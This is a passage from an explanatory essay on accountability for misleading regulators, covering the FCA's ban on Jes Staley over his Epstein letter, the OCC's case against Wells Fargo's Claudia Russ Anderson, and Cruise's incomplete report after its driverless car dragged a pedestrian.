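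Hoyt first planned a letter from Staley to Higgins, which Barclays would pass on. Staley's own lawyers instead advised a shorter letter from Higgins, which went through several versions in a week.

| Version | On the relationship | On the last contact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October | "Only occasional meetings" since Epstein's release from prison | In 2015 |
| After Wiggins's comments | Unchanged | Before Staley joined Barclays in 2015 |
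| 5 October, afternoon | Not "a close relationship" | Unchanged |
| 5 October, evening | Unchanged | "Well before" he joined |

On 4 October Higgins read the draft over the telephone to Davidson at the FCA, and the Tribunal found that Davidson asked for the letter to say that the two men were not close. Hoyt replaced the sentence about occasional meetings with this statement because he thought they meant the same thing. Higgins then suggested describing the last contact as "a long time before", and Hoyt settled on "well before". The letter became more reassuring with each version, and none of the people changing it knew the facts at first hand.

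On 6 October Hoyt emailed Staley the draft and asked whether he felt the language was "fair and accurate". They spoke the next day for about five minutes. According to Hoyt, whose account the Tribunal preferred, Staley asked about the phrase on closeness. Hoyt replied that it seemed right to him, given what Staley had told him, but that Staley had to decide for himself. Staley said it was fine. His only edit changed "are under investigation" to "have been under investigation", because Epstein had died. Higgins sent the letter on 8 October.

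The FCA took no further action until November, when JPMorgan told it about documents that had emerged in US investigations. The FCA then compelled the bank to hand over more than 1,200 emails and opened an investigation into Staley in December.

### What was wrong with the two statements

In the emails, Staley called Epstein one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025). The Tribunal gave more weight to how the two men had behaved. Staley had supported Epstein while Epstein was in prison and afterwards, and had confided in him about his career, including his talks with Barclays in 2015. When the FCA's lawyer questioned him, Staley accepted that people share such secrets only with someone they trust completely.

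Staley's lawyers pointed out that he wrote warmly to many people. Higgins confirmed this, saying that Staley's emails were, "to an Englishman", extraordinarily affectionate. The Tribunal compared the emails Staley sent to Epstein with others that he produced and found nothing in the others to match them.

The statement about contact was easier to check. Staley last emailed Epstein on 25 October 2015 and last telephoned him on about 29 October, the day after Barclays announced his appointment. He started work on 1 December, about a month later, so this contact did not end "well before" he joined. The two also exchanged messages through Staley's daughter until February 2017, and the Tribunal counted these as contact too.

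### Staley's defence

Staley argued that the FCA had asked a narrower question than it later claimed. He said the FCA wanted to know whether he had taken part in or known about Epstein's crimes, and that the letter truthfully stated he had seen nothing. Higgins had understood the enquiry similarly.

The FCA's poor records made this argument possible. It never put its question to Barclays in writing. Its short note of the August call recorded a request to explain how the bank knew there was "no impropriety to the relationship", but did not mention closeness. Neither side made a note of the October call. Davidson said that the bank's reply would serve as the record. The Tribunal found it "extraordinary" that the FCA could treat a company's letter as a substitute for its own note. Writing down the question seems a simple precaution for a regulator that may later have to prove that the answer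 was misleading.

The argument still fails. Staley's closeness to Epstein affected what he could have learned about him, so it was relevant even to the narrow question. A false statement is also still false even if nobody asked for it. If the NRC asks an engineer only about a pump, and the engineer adds that all 50 welds passed inspection, the agency may still rely on the remark about the welds.

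Staley also argued that he hadn't chosen the words. Under the FCA's theory, he said, Hoyt made an error that happened to give Staley a chance to mislead the regulator, and Staley took it. But Staley had asked Hoyt about the phrase that would have helped him, which would be odd if he hoped nobody would look at it closely.

That point deserves some weight, because a question to a lawyer can be a sincere check. But in October 2015, when a newspaper was asking about the friendship, Staley told Epstein by email that he would keep his account simple: "I've known you as a client." The Tribunal found that he had played down the relationship to Barclays ever since. Hoyt's wording was wrong because it was a fair summary of the misleading account Staley had given him.

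The general counsel's opinion that the sentence was accurate gave Staley little support, because he had not given the lawyer the facts needed to judge it. Joseph Shea of the Tennessee Valley Authority, by contrast, could point to two internal reviews as evidence that he believed he was acting properly.

On the second statement, Staley said "contact" meant meeting in person, and that he had last met Epstein in April 2015. Hoyt had also been thinking mainly of meetings. But under cross-examination Staley accepted that the word covers emails and phone calls, and the Tribunal found no evidence for his claim that Hoyt had advised him it did not. Staley also conceded that he "misspoke" when he said the relationship was not close.

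### Known to be wrong, but "reckless"

The FCA's case was that Staley had been reckless, and the Tribunal applied a test from an earlier dispute, *FCA v Thomas Seiler, Louise Whitestone*, about three executives in the Julius Baer banking group. It asked:

1. whether Staley knew that the statements were inaccurate;
2. whether he was aware of a risk that they would mislead the FCA;
3. whether it was unreasonable to take that risk.

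Staley conceded the third point if the FCA could prove the second. The Tribunal held that he knew both statements were inaccurate. He denied being aware of any risk, so the Tribunal had to infer his awareness from the circumstances. It reasoned that a chief executive who knows that a letter to his regulator is wrong, and that the regulator will probably take it at face value, must see that the letter could mislead. The inference was stronger because he had been through FCA enforcement before, when the FCA and PRA fined him £642,430 in 2018 for how he responded to a whistleblower's letter.

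The Tribunal found that Staley knew the statements were wrong and was reckless about their effect on the FCA, so "reckless" alone understates its findings. He was more like the engineer who counted 40 welds and wrote 50 than the one who ignored the blank rows. Fountain Court Chambers' *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases* (2025), a summary from the barristers' chambers of the FCA's counsel, reports both findings. Relying on recklessness made the FCA's case easier, because it had to prove only that Staley saw the risk of misleading it and accepted that risk, not that he wanted to deceive it.

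A recklessness rule might not have changed the result for David Geisen at Davis-Besse, because the majority of the NRC's board was not persuaded that he realised anything was wrong with the letters. The UK's duty of reasonable care would have put him at greater risk, because he relied heavily on other people's signatures.

### Why approving someone else's draft was enough

When the FCA announced its decision in 2023, it said that although Staley did not draft the letter, he had "no excuse for his failure to correct the misleading statements", as ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Barclays CEO Staley Fined $2.2M Over Epstein Ties* (2023) reported. The Tribunal reasoned that Staley was the only person involved who knew the true nature of the relationship, and that the letter presented its claims as things he had confirmed. It also noted that Hoyt had asked him in writing whether the language was accurate and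 told him by telephone that the judgement was his. Staley accepted in evidence that he was required to say so if the letter was not fair and accurate.

The same reasoning applies to many safety reports, because the person who drafts a letter to a regulator is often a lawyer or licensing specialist who has never seen the equipment. Suppose the licensing manager writes "all welds inspected" in good faith and sends the draft to the engineer, who watched the camera miss ten of them. If the engineer replies that the wording is fine, the engineer has misled the regulator. The NRC might have to argue over whether the engineer "submitted" anything. The UK conduct rules avoid this problem because they require people to be open with the regulator, whoever sends the letter.

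This would be much harder to apply to someone whom the drafter merely copied in. Staley received one short letter about his own life and a direct question about it. An engineer who gets a 300-page filing and has two days to object has not vouched for every sentence. If a company wants to rely on the engineer's approval, it has to specify which sentences the approval covers.

### The ban and the reduced fine

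In May 2023, the FCA decided to ban Staley from senior management and other influential roles in regulated finance and fine him about £1.8 million. He took the case to the Upper Tribunal, which heard the evidence afresh in March and April 2025 and ruled against him on 26 June. In the ruling, Judge Timothy Herrington called his behaviour a "serious failure of judgment", as The Irish Times' *Jes Staley fails to overturn ban over Jeffrey Epstein links* (2025) reported.

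The Tribunal cut the fine to £1,107,306.92 because, according to the FCA, Barclays had by then decided to withhold deferred shares that its former chief executive might otherwise have received. The FCA bases such fines on a percentage of what the person earned from the job over twelve months, then adjusts for aggravating and mitigating factors and for deterrence. Because the fine rises with earnings, it hurts a highly paid executive more than a flat amount would.

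The Tribunal decides for itself what fine is appropriate, but with a ban it asks whether the FCA could reasonably have reached that decision, and if not, sends the matter back. Solicitors Journal's *Fenech v Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) reports that the Tribunal again upheld the bans and cut the fines in a 2026 case about pension advice. But the Tribunal does not always agree with the FCA about character. It once held that the FCA had not shown that Markou, the chief executive and sole owner of a small firm, lacked integrity. The FCA appealed, and the Court of Appeal overturned most of that ruling, as A&O Shearman's *Court of Appeal overturns Upper Tribunal decision* (2025) explains. In that case the FCA had withdrawn Markou's approval to hold his post, a sanction closer to revoking a pilot's certificate.

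Staley's ban has no end date, but it leaves him free to take a junior job in finance. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Martin Cooke goes further, barring him from every function connected with regulated activities, though his fine was only £6,020. The difference probably matters little in practice to a former chief executive like Staley.

The ban took effect on 23 July 2025, the date of the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) to Staley, after the Tribunal had ruled and the time for an appeal had run out. Unlike Geisen and Shea, he had a full hearing before he was barred. More than five years and nine months passed between the letter and the ban, and Staley ran Barclays for almost two of those years while the FCA was investigating him. That delay may be tolerable when the false statement concerns a friendship that is over, but it would be harder to defend if the person were still reporting on the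 condition of a reactor.

### What a named manager adds to a rule against lying

Under the regime, the FCA knows before anything goes wrong who is responsible for each part of a bank. In the Staley case, Andrew Bailey, then head of the FCA, testified that the enquiry went to Higgins because Barclays had to consider what the press reports meant for its chief executive, and Higgins chaired the board. An official forwarded the reports within the FCA on 9 August, and Davidson spoke to Higgins six days later.

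The FCA knew to ask Higgins, who was the right person to consider whether Staley was fit for his job. It still did not get a true answer, because only Staley knew the facts and he had given Higgins a misleading version of them. The FCA could also have made its case against Staley without the written statement of responsibilities, under the rules on integrity and openness.

The statement matters more when nobody has lied, which was the case at Boeing if Mark Forkner's defence was true. Suppose one Boeing executive had been responsible, in writing, for making sure that the people who dealt with the regulator were told about design changes. The FAA could have asked that executive what system was in place and who had checked that it worked. An executive with no good answer would be at fault even without having lied or heard of MCAS.

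UK regulators have used the duty in a comparable way. In 2023 the PRA fined the former chief information officer of TSB, another bank, over a disastrous move to a new computer system. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank was properly managing its main supplier, but did not accuse him of lying.

Companies might name an expendable person, or the named person might spend more time collecting evidence of reasonable steps than taking them. Requiring approval in advance gives some protection against expendable appointees, since the regulator can refuse a candidate who lacks the authority to do the job. It is harder to stop people from putting evidence-gathering ahead of the steps themselves, and survey evidence on how the regime has changed behaviour is mixed.

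### Reform, and responsibility for AI

In July 2025 the Treasury, the FCA and the PRA published proposals to make the regime cheaper to run. The Treasury wanted to take the certification rules out of statute, so that the regulators could write lighter ones, and to reduce the number of senior roles that need advance approval. The FCA and PRA proposed smaller changes, such as more time to arrange cover when a senior manager leaves suddenly. These proposals were mainly about vetting and paperwork, and would do little to help someone in Staley's position, because his case depended on the conduct rules.

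The regime also applies when a bank uses AI. In a 2024 statement of its approach, the FCA relied on existing senior manager roles, such as those responsible for technology and for risk, rather than creating one for AI. If a bank tells the FCA that it has tested an AI lending system on every group of applicants but has tested it on only some, the FCA can ask a named executive what they did to check that claim.

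What counts as reasonable steps is less clear when the executive bought the system from another company and cannot see how it works. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance it expects from senior managers. The guidance will matter most to banks and insurers, because a company that trains an AI model and sells it to them does not normally need FCA authorisation to do so, and its executives hold no senior manager approval that the FCA could withdraw.

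## Wells Fargo: a US bank's managers and the examiners they dealt with

US bank regulators can also ban people from banking for misleading them, but only if they show that the misconduct damaged the bank, put depositors' interests at risk or benefited the person. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, used this power against Claudia Russ Anderson, a senior risk manager at Wells Fargo. In January 2025 it banned her and fined her $10 million, partly for giving its examiners false or incomplete answers about staff who had opened accounts without customers' permission. Nine months later, while her appeal was pending, the OCC settled the case without a ban, a fine or an admission of wrongdoing.

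### The three-part test for a ban

In Senate testimony, the legal scholar Da Lin (2023) traced the power to an argument that Congress could not leave banks solely to shareholders, who might seek profit at the public's expense. The test is in section 1818(e) of Title 12 of the U.S. Code. The regulator must prove three things, each on the balance of probabilities:

- Misconduct: the person broke a law or regulation, breached a fiduciary duty to the bank, or engaged in an "unsafe or unsound practice", meaning imprudent conduct that would expose the bank to abnormal risk if it continued.
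- Effect: because of the misconduct, the bank lost money or suffered other damage (or probably will), depositors' interests suffered or could have suffered, or the person gained something.
- Culpability: the person was dishonest, or showed wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety or soundness.

The NRC's rule on deliberate misconduct does not require proof of an effect. An engineer who knowingly reports that 50 welds were inspected when only 40 were breaks that rule even if the other ten are sound. Under the banking test, a regulator would also have to show a loss, a danger to depositors or a gain, such as a bonus for restarting on time.

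According to a Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) manual, regulators can ban directors, employees, controlling shareholders and independent contractors from every insured bank. Paragraph (7) of section 1818(e) extends the ban to credit unions and several other kinds of institution. The ban has no end date, but a person can return with written consent from both the agency that issued the order and the agency that supervises the institution they want to join. The agencies must make any consent public.

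Regulators seldom use this power against the leaders of large banks. Lin and Menand (2022) found in *The Banker Removal Power* that the Federal Reserve had never removed a senior executive from any of the major banks that had admitted repeated lawbreaking. In November 2025, the OCC (2025) announced a ban on Amy Jo Reid, a bank's purchasing director, who had charged at least $411,000 of personal spending to the bank's purchasing cards and submitted false documents to cover it. Cases like hers fit the test more easily, because the theft is itself misconduct, causes the bank a loss and benefits the person who commits it.

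### Four answers to the examiners

Wells Fargo gave its branch staff sales targets that many could not meet honestly. Some employees opened accounts and issued credit cards in customers' names without asking, or moved customers' money into new accounts to make the accounts look active. The consultancy PwC identified about 1.9 million unauthorised accounts from 2013 to 2016, although lawyers for the bank's former executives dispute such estimates. Russ Anderson was the group risk officer for the retail division, the Community Bank, from 2004 to August 2016. Her job included managing the risk of sales misconduct.

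The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examined Wells Fargo's sales practices in February and May 2015. In the *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025), the acting comptroller, Michael Hsu, found that Claudia Russ Anderson, a former risk officer at the bank, had misled the examiners on four subjects.

| Subject | What she told examiners | What Hsu found | Her defence |
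|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissals for sales misconduct | 30 people, then another 160 | She knew of 1,000 or more a year | The OCC already had the numbers |
| Pressure to sell | She had not heard about it from bankers at all | She knew of petitions, investigations and a protest about it | Only some "hotspots" had unreasonable targets |
| Dismissals for missing targets | Nobody lost their job for this | She knew that it could contribute to a dismissal | A senior personnel manager had told her that the bank had no code for such dismissals |
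| How the bank detected misconduct | Nothing about its cut-offs for investigation | The bank investigated only the most extreme cases | Nobody asked about cut-offs, and she had told the OCC about them in 2013 |

The strongest evidence concerned the number of dismissals. In April 2015 Russ Anderson agreed in an email that the bank had dismissed around 1,000 to 1,200 people in 2013 and that nothing had really changed since. A month later the examiners had a total of 190. She said in a deposition that she did not think the larger numbers reflected the true risk. She may have believed this, but the examiners had asked how many people the bank had dismissed, and they could have judged the risk for themselves.

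Russ Anderson's argument that the OCC already knew has some merit, because someone who believes that the examiner has the right figure is less likely to be hiding it, though the answer could still be false and material. She complained that the judge who heard her case had excluded evidence about what the OCC knew. Hsu replied that such knowledge would not have changed her duty to answer accurately. The evidence might still have helped to show what she intended.

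An examiner asked whether her conversations with personal bankers had indicated that they were under sales pressure. She could perhaps have truthfully said no if she had heard about it only from other people. But there had been a protest about sales pressure in St Paul the month before, and she later testified that it had made her think there was "still some pressure, but not excessive pressure". An examiner who heard only that she was not hearing about pressure would have got the wrong idea.

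At the hearing she first defended what she had told the examiners about dismissals for missing targets, then said under cross-examination that the bank did not dismiss people "solely" for missing them. Hsu found no evidence that she had given the examiners this qualification. In her written reply to a letter from the OCC, she had also stated without qualification that the bank could not dismiss employees for missing targets.

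The omission about cut-offs most closely resembles the weld letter. The bank monitored employees for suspicious activity, but a cut-off of 99.99%, later 99.95%, meant that it investigated only the most extreme 0.01 to 0.05% of those it flagged. A low number of detected cases was therefore poor evidence of how common the misconduct was. The examiners asked how the bank detected misconduct, but they could hardly ask about a cut-off they did not know existed. If Russ Anderson did describe the cut-offs in 2013, her description became out of date when the bank changed them in 2014 and again in April 2015.

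The OCC's examiners already doubted her candour before the scandal became public in 2016. In February 2015 one of them wrote to colleagues that getting information from her team was "like pulling teeth".

### Applying the test to lies and to poor management

After holding a 38-day hearing, administrative law judge Christopher McNeil recommended the ban and the $10 million fine in December 2022. In his summary, published by the office that provides judges for the banking agencies (OFIA, 2022), he concluded that she had limited what the bank's senior leaders, its board and regulators learned. The comptroller made the final decision.

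Hsu found that Russ Anderson had committed two kinds of misconduct. She had misled the examiners, and she had failed to challenge the sales targets, set up effective controls and pass warnings up the company. Either kind could satisfy the misconduct element. He also found that her answers broke both the general law on false statements (18 U.S.C. 1001) and the law against corruptly obstructing a bank examination (18 U.S.C. 1517). One appeals court has held that the obstruction need not concern anything material to the examination.

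Hsu reasoned that half-truths can count as false statements under section 1001. Two months later, in Patrick Thompson's case, the Supreme Court refused to read a different false-statements law as covering half-truths. The ruling would have given Russ Anderson a new argument on appeal, but it would not have fully answered the case against him, because section 1001 also covers concealment.

Hsu applied the effect element differently to Russ Anderson's bad management and to her lies to examiners. Wells Fargo paid more than $3 billion in fines and settlements. Hsu held that her management failures increased this loss by delaying the bank's response, and that it did not matter if other people were also to blame. He did not trace any of the money to what she told the examiners, and for those statements he relied instead on harm to depositors. He cited a 1994 decision in which another banking regulator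 reasoned that obstructing an official inquiry could destroy depositors' confidence that the bank would be candid with its regulator. By that reasoning, almost any serious lie to an examiner satisfies the effect element, so the element adds little.

The OCC's lawyers argued that she had gained from the misconduct because it let her keep her job. Hsu rejected this argument. He saw no evidence that she would have lost her job if she had been honest, and the bank dismissed her anyway in February 2017.

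On culpability, Hsu based his finding of personal dishonesty on the answers to the examiners, and his finding of disregard for the bank's safety on the management failures.

The OCC had first asked for a $5 million fine. It doubled the request in 2021, citing new evidence about the number of unused accounts and how Russ Anderson had misled examiners. She argued that the agency was punishing her for insisting on a hearing. The law allowed a fine for each day the misconduct lasted, and Hsu calculated that the total could have exceeded $55 million.

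### The settlement that replaced the ban

Russ Anderson appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit the day after the decision. She dropped the appeal in return for the OCC's *Consent Order* (2025), which both sides signed in October. The order set the decision aside and replaced the ban and fine with conditions on any future work for a bank. She must obey the laws that apply to the bank, including the two on false statements and obstruction, which would bind her anyway. She must also show the order to the bank's president or chief executive before accepting the job.

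She admitted nothing, and the order is not a ruling on the merits. Hsu's findings therefore no longer have legal force, but no court has rejected them. The OCC agreed not to bring the same charges again, although it may cite the conduct in a future case to show a pattern.

An OCC spokesperson told American Banker that the agency had "restricted" her from working in the industry (*OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*). That overstates the order, which lets her take any banking job as long as the employer has seen the order. She was 67 and said she had retired, so even the ban would probably have made little practical difference.

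It is unclear why the OCC gave up so much. The agency got a new head in July 2025, and Russ Anderson's lawyers thought that adding a specialist in administrative law to their team had helped. McNeil, by then retired, guessed that the agency expected to lose in the appeals courts. Money also mattered, because Wells Fargo's insurance paid for the defence of Russ Anderson and two former audit executives, which probably cost many tens of millions of dollars and possibly more than $100 million. Few managers at a small bank could have kept fighting the case for nearly six years after the charges.

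### Carrie Tolstedt and the auditors

Carrie Tolstedt ran the Community Bank and supervised Russ Anderson. In May 2015 she helped prepare a memo on sales misconduct for a committee of the bank's board, knowing it would also go to the OCC. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Wells Fargo Executive Agrees to Plead Guilty to Obstructing Bank Examination*, she left out how many people had been dismissed or had resigned during investigations, and how few of the flagged employees the bank investigated. The OCC alleged that Russ Anderson had pressed to have dismissal figures deleted from the same memo.

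Tolstedt pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination. According to American Banker's *No prison for Tolstedt in Wells Fargo scandal*, Judge Josephine Staton noted that the OCC appeared to have obtained the missing information elsewhere, but held that intent to obstruct was enough. She refused the prosecutors' request for a year in prison, partly because they had charged nobody else and she thought one person should not take the blame for the whole scandal.

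The OCC accused David Julian, the chief auditor, and Paul McLinko, who ran audits of the Community Bank, of unsafe or unsound practices connected with the sales misconduct. In January 2025 it ordered both to pay fines and comply with personal cease-and-desist orders, but banned neither (OCC, 2025). It settled with them that April (OCC, 2025).

| Person | Sanctions before any appeal | Final result |
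|---|---|---|
| Carrie Tolstedt | Ban and $17 million fine, by agreement; three years' probation, including six months' home confinement | Unchanged |
| Claudia Russ Anderson | Ban and $10 million fine | Order to obey the law and show the order to employers |
| David Julian | Cease-and-desist order and $7 million fine | Cease-and-desist order and $100,000 fine |
| Paul McLinko | Cease-and-desist order and $1.5 million fine | Cease-and-desist order and $50,000 fine |

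In January 2025 the OCC banned one of the three people who had gone to a hearing, a manager it believed had lied to examiners, and left the other two, both auditors, free to work in banking. The distinction was sensible. Poor auditing can do as much damage as a lie, but training or closer supervision may correct it. Neither helps much if the regulator can't believe what someone says.

The final penalties depended more on who kept contesting their case. Tolstedt agreed to her ban and fine. John Stumpf, the former chief executive, also accepted a ban and paid $17.5 million. The three who took their cases to the appeals courts paid a total of $150,000. Stumpf and Tolstedt were more senior, so heavier sanctions for them are not surprising, but seniority alone does not easily explain so large a gap.

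### One agency as investigator, prosecutor and judge

Russ Anderson argued that the process was unfair because the OCC served as "witness, investigator, prosecutor, and judge". Its examiners testified about what she had told them, its lawyers presented the case, and its acting head made the final decision. Gregory Coleman, the senior official who signed the charges in 2020, also testified, and signed the settlement in 2025.

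Hsu relied on *Withrow v. Larkin*, a 1975 Supreme Court ruling that one agency may combine these functions. The OCC's rules separate the staff who prosecute from those who help decide, and Hsu saw no sign that anyone had broken them. An appeals court can also review the decision. McNeil thought the accused had "more than two bites at the apple", since they could argue their case to him, to the comptroller and then to a court.

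The objection is unusually strong here because the OCC's own reputation was at stake. Russ Anderson said that after Los Angeles sued the bank in May 2015, people began asking the agency where it had been. The OCC's failure to act sooner would look more like its own fault if its examiners had already known about the dismissals than if she had misled them. Even an honest official might find it hard to judge whether colleagues had known. Aviation handles this better, because pilots can appeal to the NTSB, which is separate from the FAA.

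### Civil penalties, bans and the right to a jury

In June 2024, the Supreme Court limited the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) use of in-house judges in *SEC v. Jarkesy*. The SEC had fined George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, and barred him from the securities industry after a hearing before its own judge. The court held that when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud, the defendant has a right to a jury trial under the Seventh Amendment. It reasoned that the claim closely resembled fraud claims that courts had heard for centuries, and that a fine meant to punish or deter was the kind of remedy that courts of law imposed.

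The ruling does not cover every agency fine, because Congress can still let agencies decide disputes over "public rights", which arise from the government's own functions, without a jury. Hsu argued that bank enforcement belongs in this category because national banks exist only under federal law, and he cited several appeals court decisions that agreed. *Jarkesy* may have weakened those decisions, since they date from the 1990s. But lying to a bank examiner is less like ordinary fraud than deceiving investors is, which helps the OCC. The parties settled before the Eighth Circuit decided.

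An agency may be able to ban someone without a jury even where a fine requires one, because a ban takes no money and its main purpose is protective. Courts have long issued orders of that kind, such as injunctions, without juries. The court's reasoning in *Jarkesy* concerned the fine and did not settle whether the SEC could have imposed only the bar.

But a court may treat a ban as a penalty even if the regulator calls it protective. In *Proffitt v. FDIC*, an appeals court did so when deciding whether the FDIC had acted within the five-year time limit, because the agency's charges concerned only past conduct. The OCC accepted that the same limit applied to Russ Anderson's ban. A regulator that wants to impose a ban without a jury would be wise to explain why the person is still a risk, and perhaps not to seek a fine as well.

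### Signing for the accuracy of a report

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, deals with the problem of knowledge before anyone disputes a report. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company with publicly traded shares to sign a certificate with each annual and quarterly report. Each of them certifies that:

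- they have reviewed the report;
- as far as they know, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no omission that makes it misleading;
- as far as they know, the financial statements fairly present the company's position;
- they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have recently evaluated them, and have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses.

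Section 906 makes it a crime for an officer to certify a report knowing that it does not meet the law's requirements. The maximum penalty is 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or 20 years and $5 million if the officer acted wilfully.

Suppose the vice president who signed the weld letter after reading only the summary had also had to certify, "I have reviewed this report." The vice president could still truthfully deny knowing about the ten missing welds, but the certificate would be false. The vice president would also find it harder to say that checking the letter was somebody else's job, as David Geisen did at Davis-Besse. An American certificate makes an officer responsible for a particular report, rather than for a part of the business as the UK's senior managers regime does.

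At Wells Fargo, a certificate could have stated that the May 2015 memo included every dismissal for sales misconduct and described any limits on the bank's monitoring. Russ Anderson could not then have said that nobody asked about the cut-offs. A general promise that the memo was complete would have helped much less, because she could have argued she thought the cut-offs were immaterial.

A signature proves that the officer made the promise, but not that they knew it was false. Richard Scrushy, founder of the healthcare company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried under section 906. The jury acquitted him in 2005, although several of his former finance chiefs testified that he had known about the company's accounting fraud.

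## Cruise: a self-driving car company's incomplete crash report

On 2 October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. Many of Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company omitted it from the crash report it sent to the federal road-safety regulator that afternoon. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company paid $2 million to federal authorities over its crash reports. The authorities did not charge, fine or bar any individual in these actions.

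The fullest account is the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The firm read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former staff and contractors, but none of the regulators. It was working for Cruise and GM, but it harshly criticised Cruise's leaders.

### Why the second movement mattered

A human-driven Nissan struck the woman as she crossed against the signal and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked but still hit her. Its software misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, so after stopping for less than a tenth of a second, the car tried to pull over, moving at about 7 miles an hour.

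Cruise could fairly blame the Nissan's driver for the first impact, but its own software caused the dragging, and its other cars could have done the same. At a meeting early that afternoon, engineers asked the company's leaders whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding it. In November Cruise recalled 950 of its driving systems for a software update that would have kept the car still.

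The omission was therefore material. The cars kept running without drivers in San Francisco for three weeks after 3 October, and a regulator that knew about the dragging that day could have considered for itself whether they should.

### What staff knew by breakfast

At 3:45 a.m., Cruise's director of systems integrity, an engineer, worked out from the car's data that it had probably moved one or two car lengths with the woman underneath. He posted this in a chat channel with 77 employees. Staff discussed the dragging in a crisis meeting at 6:00. A 45-second video from nine cameras, which showed the dragging, reached the channel at 6:28, and senior leaders discussed the dragging in a meeting at 6:45. The two meetings drew 109 people in total, plus others in five conference rooms.

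The company had spent the night disputing news stories that blamed its car and left out the Nissan. It had reason to complain, but its communications staff were also telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". They kept saying this into the afternoon. The leaders had considered correcting the company's public statement but decided that doing so would damage their credibility.

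Quinn Emanuel thought this preoccupation with the press also shaped what Cruise told officials. In its talking points, Cruise explained at length who had hit the woman first, the question newspapers were covering, but did not volunteer what the car did afterwards.

### What Cruise told each authority

| Authority | Contact on 3 October | When it received the full video |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator | 10:30 a.m. video call; the video kept cutting out and nobody mentioned the dragging | 1:40 p.m. the same day |
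| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | 11:30 a.m. meeting; nobody mentioned the dragging, and the two sides disagree about which footage the DMV saw | 13 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Telephone call at about 12:30 p.m.; no mention of the dragging. The Cruise employee says he offered the video, which the commission's analyst denies | 19 October, with written answers that mentioned pulling over but not the dragging |
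| San Francisco transport, police and fire officials | 3:30 p.m. video call; the video played properly, officials asked about the movement, and Cruise confirmed it | Shown during the call |

At each meeting, Cruise's staff planned to describe the crash briefly, play the video and wait for questions, an approach they called letting "the video speak for itself". Before the NHTSA call, the deputy general counsel described the dragging as the "Biggest issue candidly", according to a colleague's notes. The team drafted an answer about it to give if someone asked.

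On the call, the engineer's home internet connection kept failing. According to at least two people present, he also paused the video once after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. The NHTSA officials did not see the car move again, so they could not ask about it. They thanked Cruise and remarked that a video was worth a thousand words. Soon afterwards, one of Cruise's lawyers told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car moved again, and that NHTSA would probably have questions once it had the complete version. Cruise sent the video that afternoon without pointing out what the officials had missed.

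It is harder to establish what Cruise showed the DMV. The agency's director was already due at Cruise's offices that day to discuss expanding the fleet, so the company had a commercial reason to keep the conversation short. The agenda linked to a 12-second clip that ended before the Cruise car hit anyone. All but one of the Cruise staff who attended said the DMV saw the full video, perhaps with interruptions. The DMV said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. A search of the engineer's computer did not show which account was right. Ten days later, when Cruise showed the DMV a different recording, an official reportedly objected that it was not the nine-camera video the DMV had seen before, which gives Cruise's account some support.

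Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone intended to mislead the regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video within hours and discussed the dragging with city officials the same day. A company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would be unlikely to have revealed it to other agencies that might tell the DMV, as one of them did.

This is good evidence against a company-wide plan, but weaker evidence about individuals, or about what they did once they saw that the approach had failed. Two interviewees gave second-hand accounts of a colleague who was relieved after the DMV meeting, and one recalled the words "we dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel replied that relief does not prove an earlier intent to deceive. But anyone who felt that relief knew the DMV had missed something important, and could have called to correct it.

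### How the written report left it out

Cruise had less excuse for leaving details out of its written report, because a failed connection could not interrupt it. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2024), the settlement with Cruise, explains that companies had to report such a crash within a day and update the report on the tenth day. The form asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

A paralegal drafted the first report and sent it to three colleagues for approval at 11:30 a.m., just as one of them, the deputy general counsel, was due in the DMV meeting. The reviewers changed the wording to say the Nissan was "deflecting" the pedestrian in front of the Cruise car instead of "launching" her, and cut a line saying the car was undamaged. Nobody brought up that the Cruise car had dragged her. Cruise filed the report at 2:37 p.m., about an hour after it sent NHTSA the video.

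A week later the paralegal asked colleagues whether they had any news about the incident, and about the pedestrian in particular. One answered, "Unfortunately no." He meant he had heard nothing about her medical condition, but the paralegal thought he meant the incident as well and told NHTSA there were no updates. No lawyer appears to have checked this second report.

The dragging first appeared in an update on 3 November, after GM had pressed for a fuller account and Cruise's chief legal officer had told staff to include it. More than 100 people at Cruise had heard the facts, but the person assigned to write the report says he hadn't. This differs from Barclays, where the people drafting the letter about Jes Staley didn't know the facts and had to rely on him.

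### Three employees and the test of knowledge

No authority accused any of these employees personally. Quinn Emanuel's account is not a tribunal's finding, but it is detailed enough to compare the employees' conduct with the states of mind that the law distinguishes.

If the paralegal was unaware of the dragging, neither omission was close to deliberate misconduct. The first would be an honest mistake. The second may have been negligent, because *Forbes* had published a local politician's claim about the dragging four days earlier and a careful person might have asked a follow-up question.

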